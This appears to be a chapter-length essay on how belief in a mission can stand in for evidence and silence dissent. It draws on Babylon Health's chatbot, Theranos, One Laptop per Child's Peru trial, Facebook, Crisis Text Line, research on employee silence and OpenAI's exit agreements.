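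Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, thanked Fraser and colleagues and agreed that the company needed larger studies with real patients. He added that it had never meant to claim that its AI was better than doctors "in natural settings". That is a fair description of the study, but Babylon's publicity had said that its chatbot outscored doctors in "robust tests". The company also told Management in Practice that people should celebrate such advances because they would help to make health care "accessible and affordable to all". It was answering a question about method by appealing to its mission. Affordable advice helps people only if it is good, and Fraser and colleagues had asked Babylon to show that its advice was.

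### David Watkins's tests

David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, had been posting videos of the chatbot's mistakes on Twitter under the name Dr Murphy. In one example, according to Powell, he entered the same chest pain for a man and a woman. The chatbot told the man to go to an emergency department, but gave the woman information about panic attacks and suggested she see her GP.

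In 2020 Watkins revealed his identity and debated Babylon on the BBC programme Newsnight. The company responded with a long statement that called him a troll and analysed his use of the chatbot. It said he had spent the equivalent of five weeks running 2,400 tests, complained about fewer than 100 of them, and posted "over 6,000 misleading attacks", according to MobiHealthNews' *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*. A panel of the company's senior clinicians reviewed each complaint and found 20 "genuine errors", which Babylon said it had fixed immediately, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’* reported. Watkins told Pulse that he had simply entered common complaints and symptoms that should raise an alarm (*Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*).

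Babylon evidently thought these figures discredited Watkins, but they support him. If he complained about fewer than 100 tests and 20 of the complaints were right, then more than one in five identified a real fault, even with the company's own doctors as judges. That is a high rate for a tool that people use to decide whether to go to hospital. The 20 errors are less than 1% of the 2,400 tests, but this is weak evidence of how often the chatbot failed patients, because Watkins chose what to enter. It matters more that an unpaid outsider found 20 faults that the company had missed.

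To its credit, Babylon checked the critic's cases whatever it thought of him, and corrected the errors it found. It also said that it had repeatedly invited him to meet its doctors and that he had refused. But in public it discounted his criticism by calling him a troll, even though 20 of his findings had been confirmed. Other doctors considering testing the chatbot would also have noticed that Babylon was willing to publish an analysis of a critic's searches.

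The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's medical device regulator, met Watkins that October. In December its clinical director for devices wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." Lintern (2021) reported the letter the following March in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*. Babylon replied, accurately, that the agency had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty, but it did not address whether Watkins was right.

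The letter was not a ruling against Babylon. The agency said some of the issues fell outside its powers and that it could not discuss any investigation because of confidentiality. Watkins had also complained about weak regulation of such apps in general, so the agency could share his concerns without agreeing about every test. Even so, "all valid" is hard to reconcile with "misleading attacks".

### Growth and bankruptcy

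Powell attributes Babylon's collapse to "blitzscaling", a strategy of growing as fast as possible and paying for it with ever larger rounds of investment. Parsa said that the company had been "spending money like there is no tomorrow". One widely publicised partnership, with a hospital trust in Wolverhampton, was meant to serve 300,000 people, but only 5,000 signed up. Babylon then tried to leave many of its British contracts and expand in the United States, where its costs exceeded its income. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 and sold GP at Hand to a company called eMed. The chatbot's mistakes did not cause the collapse, so the bankruptcy is not evidence that Watkins and the Lancet critics were right about the software, though they may well have been.

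Powell's account suggests financial pressure as a strong alternative explanation to sincere belief. A company that must impress investors every year or two has good reason to announce that its AI beat doctors, whether or not anyone there wants to help the poor. Powell also cites former employees who told Wired that the symptom checkers used decision trees that were "not very complex", and that a specialist slept in the office before a BBC interview to get a demonstration ready.

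Watkins and Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who had worked at Babylon for about a year, told MedCity News that many employees had known the AI was a sham. If so, Babylon has more in common with Theranos than its published research suggests. But both men were speaking after the company had collapsed, and Watkins had never worked there. "Sham" could also mean either that Babylon exaggerated by calling a simple decision tree AI, though such a tree can give useful advice, or that it invented results, which would be fraud. Harvey had not made his doubts public while Babylon was in business, so his account also points to the organisational silence that can leave leaders badly informed.

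### What Theranos staff reported

Holmes started Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and investors eventually valued it at $10 billion. In September 2013 it began testing the blood of customers at Walgreens pharmacies. The miniLab, the device Holmes had promised, was still unreliable, so the company used an older one called the Edison, which could perform only one of the four main types of blood test. McGinn (2022), in *Startup Ethics*, reports that Theranos came to offer more than 240 tests but ran only about a dozen of them on the Edison. For most of the others it still needed to draw blood with an ordinary needle.

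Tyler Shultz joined that year and helped check the Edison's accuracy. In one experiment the device detected 65% of samples containing syphilis, and 80% on a second run, but the company claimed 95% in its report. Shultz took his concerns to Holmes, who referred him to a vice-president. He also objected to how Theranos handled the regular outside checks that every laboratory must pass. The company submitted results from machines bought from other manufacturers, although it was testing many patients on the Edison. Using a false name, Shultz described this to an official in New York State, who replied that it was a form of cheating.

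When Shultz wrote to Holmes again, her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, replied with a severe reprimand. Shultz resigned. Theranos later threatened to sue him, and his legal bills reached $400,000, according to *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (Tourish and Willmott, 2023).

Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, worked in the same laboratory. Before testing one patient's vitamin D level, she ran a routine quality check on the Edison, and it failed twice. A colleague deleted two of the data points, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung later refused to use the Edison for a hepatitis C test and used a commercial kit instead, which angered Balwani. When she raised the failed checks with him, he told her to decide whether she wanted to work there. She resigned in April 2014. In September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories,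 whose inspectors soon arrived unannounced. In July 2016 the agency barred Theranos from running a laboratory.

Shultz and Cheung are two of the ten scientists and engineers whose conduct McGinn examines and finds ethically responsible. Eight of them tried to persuade a manager, usually Holmes or Balwani, to stop or change something, and none seems to have succeeded. Eight of the ten resigned, and Theranos fired the other two. The earliest cases date from a pilot study for the drug company Pfizer, in which terminally ill cancer patients used a prototype at home. Ana Arriola, the chief design architect, asked Holmes to pause the study until the device was reliable, and left when Holmes refused. Aaron Moore, an engineer, warned that older patients would struggle to use the device correctly. He left in 2008, seven years before the press reported the company's problems.

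McGinn deliberately chose people who had behaved well, and he notes that others at Theranos arguably did not, so his cases can't show how common such conduct was. Most of the details come from *Bad Blood* by John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company. Carreyrou depended on people who were willing to talk, but Cheung and two of the others later testified in court. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed test development, said under oath that she had urged Holmes to delay the Walgreens launch because the Edison was still failing. Holmes replied that she had promised it to customers and did not have much choice.

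This evidence bears on what Holmes believed because it largely rules out ignorance. People with the right expertise repeatedly told her about the problems.

### Holmes's answer and the verdict

The Wall Street Journal published its first investigation of Theranos in October 2015. Holmes appeared on the business channel CNBC that evening and said that this is what happens when you work to change things. She said that people first think you are crazy, then they fight you, and then you change the world.

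A founder could give that answer about a good product or a useless one. It also implies that criticism is a sign of success, but Holmes does not seem to have taken Theranos's earlier years of admiring coverage as a sign of failure.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on three counts of defrauding investors and one of conspiring to do so. It acquitted her on four counts that concerned patients and could not agree on three more that concerned investors. The acquittals mean that prosecutors did not prove she had set out to defraud the people who paid for tests, but they do not show that the tests worked or that she had been honest about them. In July another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. Holmes received 11 years in prison and Balwani 13.

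Lying to investors about what a machine can do today is fraud, even if the person lying is certain that it will work next year, so neither jury had to decide whether Holmes believed in her mission.

### Noble beliefs and ignoble ends

Tourish and Willmott, two management scholars, argue that Theranos's leaders imposed noble beliefs on their staff to mask ignoble ends. They call this method "hegemonic totalism", in which leaders promote a single grand ideal, treat doubt as disloyalty, and enforce the ideal with surveillance and the threat of dismissal. Balwani checked the security logs daily to see when employees had come and gone. Staff called sacked colleagues "the disappeared". In 2014, after some employees had left, Holmes told a meeting that she was building a religion and that anyone who did not believe in it should leave.

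On this account, the mission motivated people and also gave those with doubts a respectable reason to go along. Tourish and Willmott borrow an example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a shopkeeper displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" to stay out of trouble. He can tell himself that there is nothing wrong with workers uniting. Similarly, an employee who had lost faith in the Edison could still tell herself that better health care was worth supporting.

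It is unclear how many employees believed in the mission. Cheung recalled that she was "super sold on the vision" and that other employees had fallen in love with it too. Tourish and Willmott think the surveillance shows that many others were unconvinced, because committed staff would not need watching. This does not really follow, because companies also watch staff to protect trade secrets, and a founder with something to hide might be especially nervous of sincere believers, who would be the most upset to learn the truth. Cheung's enthusiasm for the vision, for example, did not stop her from reporting the laboratory.

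The claim that the beliefs masked something is harder to establish, because it implies that Holmes knew her real ends were different. Tourish and Willmott are inconsistent about this, since they also write that celebrity can turn chief executives into "devoted dupes of their own propaganda" and conjecture that this happened to Holmes. If it did, she was at least partly sincere. They suspect that many workplaces have milder versions of the same system. This is possible, but a single extreme case is not enough evidence for it.

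### Deceit that depends on belief

Shultz described Theranos as two worlds: the carpeted offices, where Holmes was "a goddess", and the tiled laboratories, where "nothing works". This division helped anyone who wanted to deceive outsiders, because people who never saw a failed test could promote the company with complete sincerity. Sincerity is more convincing than acting and much easier to keep up for years.

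Investors and directors played a similar part. Tourish and Willmott report that Theranos showed two potential investors accurate results from commercial machines and pretended they came from the miniLab. It also gave investors financial projections ten times higher than its internal ones. The board included two former US secretaries of state and a former secretary of defense, but hardly anyone who knew about blood testing. One director, General James Mattis, called Holmes "a revolutionary in the truest sense". He presumably meant it, and his presence might reasonably have reassured a new investor. Patients had even less chance of checking the company's claims. More than 75,000 Walgreens customers in Arizona later received refunds averaging about $62.

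Deceit and sincere belief are therefore rival explanations of one person's conduct, but both can explain a company's. Theranos showed investors false figures out of deceit, but sincere belief explains why so many capable people repeated its claims and so few asked to see the machine work. An investigator who interviewed only the office staff might have found them all sincere and concluded that the company was honest.

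Babylon may fit the pattern less closely. If Harvey is right, the employees who knew the software best were the ones who doubted it. Parsa could still have believed what he said in public, particularly if few of them told him about their doubts.

### Telling a believing founder from a lying one

A founder may sincerely want cheap blood tests for everyone and also know that her machine does not work yet. If she tells investors that it works, she may be lying for a cause she believes in, which is a form of noble-cause reasoning. Evidence that she worked long hours or had feared needles since childhood, as Holmes said she had, can only help show that she believed in the mission. To show that she lied, an investigator has to find out what she knew about the machine when she made the claim.

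| Evidence | If the founder believes the claim | If the founder knows it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Investors and managers see similar figures, perhaps all too optimistic | Investors see much better figures than managers do |
| Official checks | The company tests the product it sells | The company tests something else that will pass |
| Bad results | Staff argue about them but keep them on record | Staff delete them or leave them out |
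| Independent testing | Often welcome, because the founder expects to do well | The company refuses it or controls what testers see |

The evidence in the first three rows looks bad for Theranos. The official checks are especially strong evidence, because a company that trusted the Edison would have had little reason to submit another manufacturer's results. Holmes did not run those checks herself, so the case against her also depends on showing that she knew, which is why Shultz's emails and Gangakhedkar's testimony are important.

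Babylon's record is better than Theranos's. It published the poor ratings its own GP gave the system, and it corrected errors found by Watkins, a critic it despised. According to MedCity News, it also invited him to take part in an independent analysis of his tests, although it had not yet published a peer-reviewed study of the triage system. This record is consistent with a company that broadly believed in its software and oversold it.

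How a founder treats critics is much less informative about whether she believes her own claims. Babylon threatened to sue its regulator, and Theranos threatened to sue its former staff. A founder has a reason to want critics to stop whether she is lying and fears that they are right, or believes her claims and thinks the critics are wrong and are harming patients by delaying the product.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Theranos, because it faced more scrutiny than Babylon. Prosecutors questioned Theranos's staff under oath and could use the company's internal records, whereas the public has seen far less of what Babylon's managers told one another. The most useful of Babylon's internal messages would probably be those from June 2018, when someone presented a cautious study of 51 practice cases as news that an AI had beaten doctors at their own exam.

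## When good intentions stand in for evidence of results

Babylon's doctors could check whether the chatbot had named the right disease. It is much harder to tell whether a laptop has improved a child's education, or whether joining a social network has made someone better off. Laptops and users are easy to count, and an organisation convinced of its product's value may come to treat those counts as the result.

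A simple formula shows what goes wrong:

total benefit = number of people reached × average benefit to each

Counting the people reached is enough when good studies have already established the average benefit. A clinic that gives measles vaccines can report how many children it vaccinated without running a new trial. But if an organisation merely assumes the benefit, a study that finds no benefit will seem beside the point. Staff can trust the critic, accept every fact in the study, and still think the work is going well because they are reaching more people than last year.

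There is a duller explanation for the same habit, which is that reach costs little to measure and donors and investors ask for it.

### Laptops and electricity

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced a laptop that would cost $100. His nonprofit, One Laptop per Child (OLPC), planned to sell it to the governments of poor countries, which would give one to every child. His colleague Seymour Papert supplied the theory of learning and expected children to teach themselves and one another to use the laptop. In *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?*, Warschauer and Ames (2010) report that Negroponte predicted 100 to 150 million laptops by 2008. OLPC eventually sold just under three million, at about $200 each, according to Ames (2021) in *Laptops alone can’t bridge the digital divide*.

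Negroponte told a TED audience in 2006 that because One Laptop per Child was humanitarian and nonprofit, "to criticize it is a little bit stupid", according to EdSurge's *What Happened to the '$100 Laptop'?* (2019). He was also impatient with testing. OLPC News' *One Laptop Per Child and Premature Scaling*, by the education researcher Robert Kozma, quotes him as saying that "the days of pilot projects are over". Countries that wanted to try a few thousand laptops first could go to the back of the line.

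Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, argued that laptops no more needed a pilot project with control groups to show that they helped children learn than electricity did to show that it improved people's lives. If he was right about the benefit, every year of testing would deprive children of it. But anyone can see a light come on, whereas children learn something every year with or without a laptop, so only a comparison can show what the laptop added. Robert Kozma replied that a country that skips the pilot is in effect running a nationwide experiment, and that poor countries are least able to bear a failed one.

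The evidence available at the time gave some reason for hope. Warschauer and Ames cite laptop programmes in US schools, such as Maine's, that seemed to improve students' writing. Those programmes also paid for teacher training, technical support and a gradual introduction. One Laptop per Child (OLPC) thought most of these steps were too slow. Skipping pilots also caused practical problems. The laptop's keyboard wore out in normal use, a fault that Warschauer and Ames think more testing would have caught. In Uruguay, a third of reported technical problems required a new keyboard.

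Negroponte also had a sales reason to dislike pilots. OLPC at first took orders only in lots of a million, and a low price depended on high volume. A nonprofit can want large orders as badly as a company does, and it can also fear an unfavourable study. These motives may help explain a response described at an MIT debate in December 2010. MIT News' *Tech support?* reports that Rachel Glennerster, who ran an MIT research centre specialising in randomised trials, said colleagues had offered to evaluate OLPC and been told "you don't get it, it's transformative". She pointed out that treating children for intestinal worms cost about 50 cents per child per year and improved attendance, while a laptop cost about a dollar a week.

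Negroponte answered that OLPC had taken part in "an enormous amount of evaluation" and that the Inter-American Development Bank and others had assessed it positively. The bank's preliminary evaluation in Peru found that parents and teachers liked the programme. According to Warschauer and Ames, it also found that about one teacher in ten received technical support. They add that some of the country's rural schools had no electricity.

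Negroponte did not consistently oppose research. After criticism, he said OLPC would pay for some, as OLPC News reported in *Negroponte says OLPC will invest in empirical research*. By 2012 he had started a pilot project in two Ethiopian villages to test whether tablets alone could teach children to read.

### The trial in Peru

Peru bought more laptops than any other country, and its education ministry agreed to a proper test. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 319 small rural schools. A lottery had assigned 209 of them to receive laptops and 110 to go without, so any later difference between the groups should be due to the laptops or to chance.

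After about 15 months, 82% of students in the laptop schools had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26% in the other schools. Their average score in maths and language was 0.003 standard deviations higher, which is practically zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.11, so the trial could have missed a small gain or loss. The laptops also came with around 200 books, in communities where most children had five or fewer books at home, but the children's reading habits did not change.

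In the one encouraging result, students with laptops did better on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly five months of normal progress. The evidence was borderline (p = 0.068).

In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) followed 531 other schools from the same lottery for ten years. Their later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), gives the likely reasons for the results.

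| Outcome | After 15 months | Long-run study |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and language | No measurable effect | No measurable effect; gains above 0.05 standard deviations ruled out in second grade |
| General cognitive skills | Possible gain of 0.11 standard deviations | No gain |
| Computer skills | Most students could operate the laptop | Better with OLPC's laptop, little better with desktops, no better with the internet |
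| Moving up a grade each year | Not reported | Down by one percentage point |
| Finishing school, entering university | Too early to tell | No significant effect |

The government gave some laptops to the comparison schools from 2011, which could have hidden a benefit. But Cueto and colleagues found the same results using only the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger. Teachers who received training showed no measurable improvement in digital skills and used the laptops in class only slightly more than other teachers did. The study shows that these laptops, delivered in this way, did not help children learn, though it does not rule out that computers can.

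### How supporters answered

Oscar Becerra, who had run Peru's laptop programme, had supported the trial and helped to carry it out. When the results came in, he published a long defence of the programme, *An Alternative Reading of the IADB Study on Peru's OLPC Implementation*. He wrote that better test scores had never been the main goal. The programme was supposed to give children more options in life, and he thought the trial had proved that it did, in part because he took the large rise in computer access and use as evidence of benefit.

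Becerra also made testable claims. He was convinced that the children's skills would transfer easily to other computers, and he hoped that their cognitive gains would lead to better test scores. Both expectations were reasonable in 2012, but the long-run study found little transfer to desktops and no cognitive gains. Becerra ended with a saying popularly credited to Don Quixote, that barking dogs are a sign of progress, and Holmes saw her critics in much the same way.

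Rodrigo Arboleda of OLPC said that the main goal was social inclusion, and that a study in Lima, where schools had electricity and the internet, would have found better attendance and fewer drop-outs (Oppenheimer, 2012, in *One laptop per child plan works*). His objection to the choice of schools was partly fair. The trial included only schools with electricity, but hardly any of them had internet access. A later experiment gave primary school children in Lima laptops with internet access for use at home. It found no short-term gain in achievement, according to Cueto and colleagues' 2024 working paper, though Arboleda had not predicted one.

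OLPC's mission statement promised "joyful, self-empowered learning" and did not mention test scores, so it would be too harsh to say that its supporters simply changed the goal after disappointing results. But the goal was so vague that hardly any result could show a programme had failed to meet it, and the number of laptops was one of the few things left to measure.

Morgan Ames, who spent seven months studying an OLPC project in Paraguay, gives the fullest explanation of why believers were unmoved. In *Charismatic Technology* she borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, in which followers believe that a leader has extraordinary powers, and applies it to the laptop. Admirers valued the laptop for what it was supposed to do, and kept praising features that failed or never existed, such as a hand crank for charging it. Many of the developers remembered teaching themselves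 to program as children and expected children everywhere to do the same. They tended to forget that they had grown up in comfortable homes, often with a parent who was an engineer, and that most of their classmates had not cared about computers.

Ames also describes how, when every child has the tool and the expected change does not come, the failure seems to be the child's. OLPC's leaders had said that children could do most of the repairs themselves. But just over a year after the handout in Paraguay, 15% of the laptops did not work, and children could not fix most of the faults, as Ames explained in Jenkins's *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019). She found a handful of children who learned to program or developed other skills. All of them had a mother, aunt or other carer who encouraged them, so even these successes count against the idea that a child needs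 only a laptop.

Ames's account of where the conviction came from is persuasive. Her explanation of why it lasted is partly circular, because she treats devotion despite contrary evidence as one of the signs of charisma. She also notes that many former supporters had lost interest within a decade. Those who remained were bound to be the most committed and may not be typical of those who once believed.

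### Connecting people

On 18 June 2016, a day after Facebook Live captured the shooting death of a man in Chicago, Facebook vice-president Andrew Bosworth posted a memo to staff called "The Ugly". He wrote that connecting people could lead to someone's death, by exposing them to bullies or helping terrorists organise an attack, and that Facebook connected people anyway. Santa Clara University's *We Connect People* quotes his claim that anything that connects more people more often is "*de facto* good". Bosworth added that this was perhaps the only area where "the metrics do tell the true story".

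OLPC's supporters mostly denied there was a problem. In his memo, Bosworth admitted the harm but wrote that the growth work was still justified. His argument resembles noble-cause reasoning, but someone who breaks a rule for a good end usually has a particular benefit in mind, such as saving a patient. Bosworth gave examples of good and bad connections without asking which were more common.

BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it (Ortutay, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*, 2018). He had wanted to start a debate, which he said had improved the company's products (VentureBeat, *Facebook VP's memo suggests relentless growth is good*, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he and most people at the company had disagreed strongly with the memo. "We've never believed the ends justify the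 means," he said in a statement printed by The Next Web (2018), adding that the company had changed its mission the year before because connecting people was not enough by itself.

A private document is usually good evidence of what its author believes, unless it was written to provoke. Bosworth's explanation that this was his aim is plausible, and Facebook changed its mission before the memo leaked. Still, he attributed the view to "we", and it would have been an odd provocation if nobody at Facebook had thought that way. The memo also doesn't show how much of the view came from belief and how much from money. It credited the company's success to its growth tactics, and Facebook sells advertising, so the growth it treated as a measure of the good it did also indicated its future revenue.

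Free Basics gave mobile customers in India free access to Facebook and a limited set of other websites. Critics objected that Facebook would be deciding which parts of the internet poor people could see. In the Times of India in December 2015, Mark Zuckerberg compared the service to a public library and asked who could possibly be against it. He also said that half of those who first went online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days. That figure is relevant to the worry that people would get stuck in the free version, but it came from Facebook and does not show how many of them would have gone online anyway.

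When India's telecoms regulator asked whether companies should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites, Facebook prompted its users to send the regulator a ready-made message supporting Free Basics. Facebook was responding to an objection about the service's terms by showing how many people liked it. The regulator complained that the messages did not answer its questions, and that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". In February 2016 it banned such pricing, which ended Free Basics in India.

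By the time Bosworth wrote his memo about hypothetical deaths, Facebook had already been linked to real ones in Myanmar. Two men died in riots in Mandalay in July 2014 after a false accusation of rape spread on the platform. Reuters reported in 2018 that researchers and activists had been warning the company since 2013, and that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problem posts spoke Burmese. From August 2017 a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

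In November 2018, Facebook published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR on its role in Myanmar. The company acknowledged that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Facebook deserves credit for publishing the report, but BSR concentrated on what the company should do next and did not estimate how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

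Money probably explains Facebook's shortage of reviewers in Myanmar better than belief does. Reviewers are expensive, and Myanmar brought in little advertising revenue. In Germany, where a 2017 law threatened fines of up to €50 million for leaving illegal posts online, Facebook soon had more than a thousand people checking content. If belief in connecting people had been the main reason for neglecting the harm, the company would probably have been about as careless in Germany. Belief may still have made the neglect easier to accept, since each new user in Myanmar looked like progress.

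### A helpline's data

Crisis Text Line, an American charity founded in 2013, lets people in distress text with trained volunteers. By 2020 they had exchanged more than 100 million messages. The charity analysed the messages to identify the people at highest risk of suicide so that volunteers could answer them first, which is a good example of using data from many conversations to help the next person. In 2018 it also launched Loris, a for-profit customer service software company, and gave it data from the conversations with identifying details removed. The charity owned part of Loris, and Nancy Lublin, who had founded both, ran them at the same time for a while.

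The objection was about consent. Crisis Text Line disclosed its data sharing in its terms of service, which someone thinking of suicide is unlikely to study. No one is known to have identified a texter from the data. Tim Reierson, a volunteer, campaigned against the practice with a website and a petition, and the charity dismissed him. Politico reported the arrangement with Loris on 28 January 2022. The charity at first defended it, pointing out that the data were anonymous and that texters had agreed to the terms. On 31 January it ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data.

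On the same day, danah boyd, a board member since the charity's early years, explained her reasoning at length on her blog. She is a well-known researcher on technology and privacy, so she is unlikely to have been ignorant of the issue. She wrote that the news would have outraged her too if she had not known the context. She described a series of decisions about using texters' data, starting with ranking messages by risk, and said the earlier ones had influenced the decision about Loris. She also recognised that consent means little in a crisis. She wrote that the board had now concluded that sharing the data with Loris had been wrong.

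Few people in boyd's position explain themselves in such detail, and her account is especially useful because it shows how a breach can look to the people responsible, even when they have thought about it. Each use of the data seemed to serve people in distress, so a further use could look like a small step. But ranking messages by risk helps texters directly, while Loris's customer service software could help them only if Loris sent money back to the charity. She wrote the account during a scandal, so minutes of the board's 2018 meetings would be better evidence of what its members thought that year.

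Commercial motives are hard to separate from belief in the mission here because the money was partly meant to fund it. A helpline needs income to answer more people, and Loris offered some that did not depend on donors. Loris could also have made its other shareholders rich. The board's sincerity would not have protected texters from harm caused by acting on either motive.

The reversal took three days, although the board can have learned little from the news reports that it did not already know. boyd wrote that the charity had shared no data with Loris since changing its leadership in June 2020, and that the board had prioritised other problems. The board could therefore have ended the agreement up to about a year and a half earlier without interrupting any data sharing.

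## Dissent among staff who believe in the mission

Belief in a cause may keep people quiet about its faults, but it can also lead them to speak up. Tim Reierson cared enough about Crisis Text Line to volunteer for it, but he campaigned publicly against its use of texters' data. Some research supports each effect, and staff at AI companies have recently provided examples of both.

### How doubts disappear from view

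In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which staff widely withhold concerns because they think speaking up is useless or risky. This can happen in any workplace, but a mission may add to it, partly by influencing who works there, which can make dissent rare even if nobody suppresses it. Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that people apply to organisations whose goals they share, that organisations hire the applicants who fit, and that those who don't fit tend to leave.

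Staff who develop doubts but stay may keep quiet out of loyalty. An engineer who suspects that her company's sepsis alert misses some cases may worry that hospitals will stop using it if they find out, and patients will lose a tool that usually works. Saying nothing therefore feels to her like protecting patients. Her colleagues hear no objection and assume she is satisfied.

Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees seriously doubt its main product. Ten of them leave, and the company replaces them with believers. Of the 20 doubters who remain, 15 say nothing. Employees now hear five dissenters, although 20 of their colleagues have doubts. Each silent doubter will conclude that nearly everyone else is convinced, so they will expect to be more alone in speaking up than they would be. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance.

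### Research on silence and loyalty

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about raising problems with their bosses. Of these, 85% recalled keeping an important concern to themselves at least once. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or think badly of them. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment. About a fifth did not want to cause trouble for someone else.

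The sample was small, and the researchers did not select people for their belief in a mission, so the study is useful mainly as a baseline. If most employees of ordinary companies have at some point kept a serious concern to themselves, silence at a mission-driven company needs no special explanation. Hardly any of the reasons people gave for staying silent had to do with protecting a cause. Loyal silence like the sepsis engineer's remains plausible, but these interviews do little to support it.

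*The Call of the Wild* (Bunderson and Thompson, 2009) draws on interviews with 23 zookeepers and a survey of 982 more at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Zookeeping pays badly and involves a lot of cleaning, but many keepers felt born to do it. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. An employer can exploit such keepers, because they will put up with a great deal before they leave the animals.

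But Bunderson and Thompson also found that keepers with a calling held their zoos to a higher standard. These keepers saw good animal care as the zoo's moral duty, and in interviews some were quick to suspect managers of neglecting it. A calling therefore seems to make people more tolerant of their own poor treatment and less tolerant of harm to what they care about. The survey did not measure whether the keepers actually complained, and it could not show that the calling came before the attitudes.

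The zookeepers were more loyal to the animals than to the zoo, and research on whistleblowing suggests that this difference matters. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) used a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees and found that moral concerns helped to predict who reported wrongdoing, even after accounting for practical features of the workplace.

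The same three psychologists had earlier described whistleblowing as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. In a 2013 study, they asked 74 people to write about a time they had reported unethical behaviour, and another 61 about a time they had kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words about fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, who used twice as many about loyalty. People may choose flattering reasons in hindsight, but in a related experiment, participants who had just written an essay praising fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than those who had praised loyalty.

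Belief in a mission could make an employee either less or more willing to report her company. She will feel that reporting it betrays the cause if she sees the company and the cause as the same thing, but loyalty to the cause becomes a reason to speak if she thinks the company is failing it.

### When committed members dissent

The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). The model predicts how members respond to a group's norms based on how strongly they identify with the group and whether they think the norms are harming it.

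| Member's tie to the group | Sees no harm in the norm | Thinks the norm harms the group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Conforms out of loyalty | Dissents, or conforms uneasily |
| Weak | Conforms passively | Disengages or leaves |

Dissent is unpleasant and often risky, so people who care little about a group have no good reason to take it on when they can more easily look for another job. Someone who cares a lot has more to gain from changing the group and will sometimes accept the risk. If Packer is right, managers who treat every critic as disloyal often misjudge people who are committed to the group.

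The model allows for uneasy conformity, in which a committed member sees the harm but keeps quiet because dissent might hurt the group even more, for example when a rival would exploit a public row. This makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because a strongly committed member who sees a problem may either speak up or say nothing.

In *Avoiding groupthink* (2009), Packer found that strongly identified members were willing to voice dissenting opinions about problems that affected the whole group, while weakly identified members stayed silent. In *Loyal deviance* (2010), Packer and Alison Chasteen had participants think about how a norm might harm either the group or individuals. Strongly identified members became more willing to disagree when they thought about harm to the group.

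These results go against the simple claim that commitment silences people. However, they come mostly from students reporting how willing they would be to express a view, and none of them stood to lose a salary, a visa or shares in the company. The model also applies only once members notice the harm. Motivated reasoning could stop a sincere believer from noticing it, and Packer's work doesn't show that committed people notice problems as readily as others do.

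### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares in the company's profits that they had already earned), which for many was most of what they owned.

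Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is unusually good evidence that his concern was sincere, because he had no assurance of getting the money back.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents with similar provisions. The signature doesn't prove he had read the relevant clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released most former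 staff from the non-disparagement terms.

American companies often include non-disparagement terms when they pay people to leave, but OpenAI was much more aggressive in threatening equity that employees had already earned. Its agreements are mainly evidence that former staff kept quiet for financial reasons. People who could lose a fortune by speaking have a reason to say nothing, whatever they think of the mission. If belief alone had been enough to keep former staff loyal, OpenAI would have had little need for the agreements.

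The agreement forbade people to mention it, so others could not take it into account. Before May 2024, outsiders and current employees who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI might have mistaken this for a good sign.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. (Whistleblower laws, they wrote, mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.)

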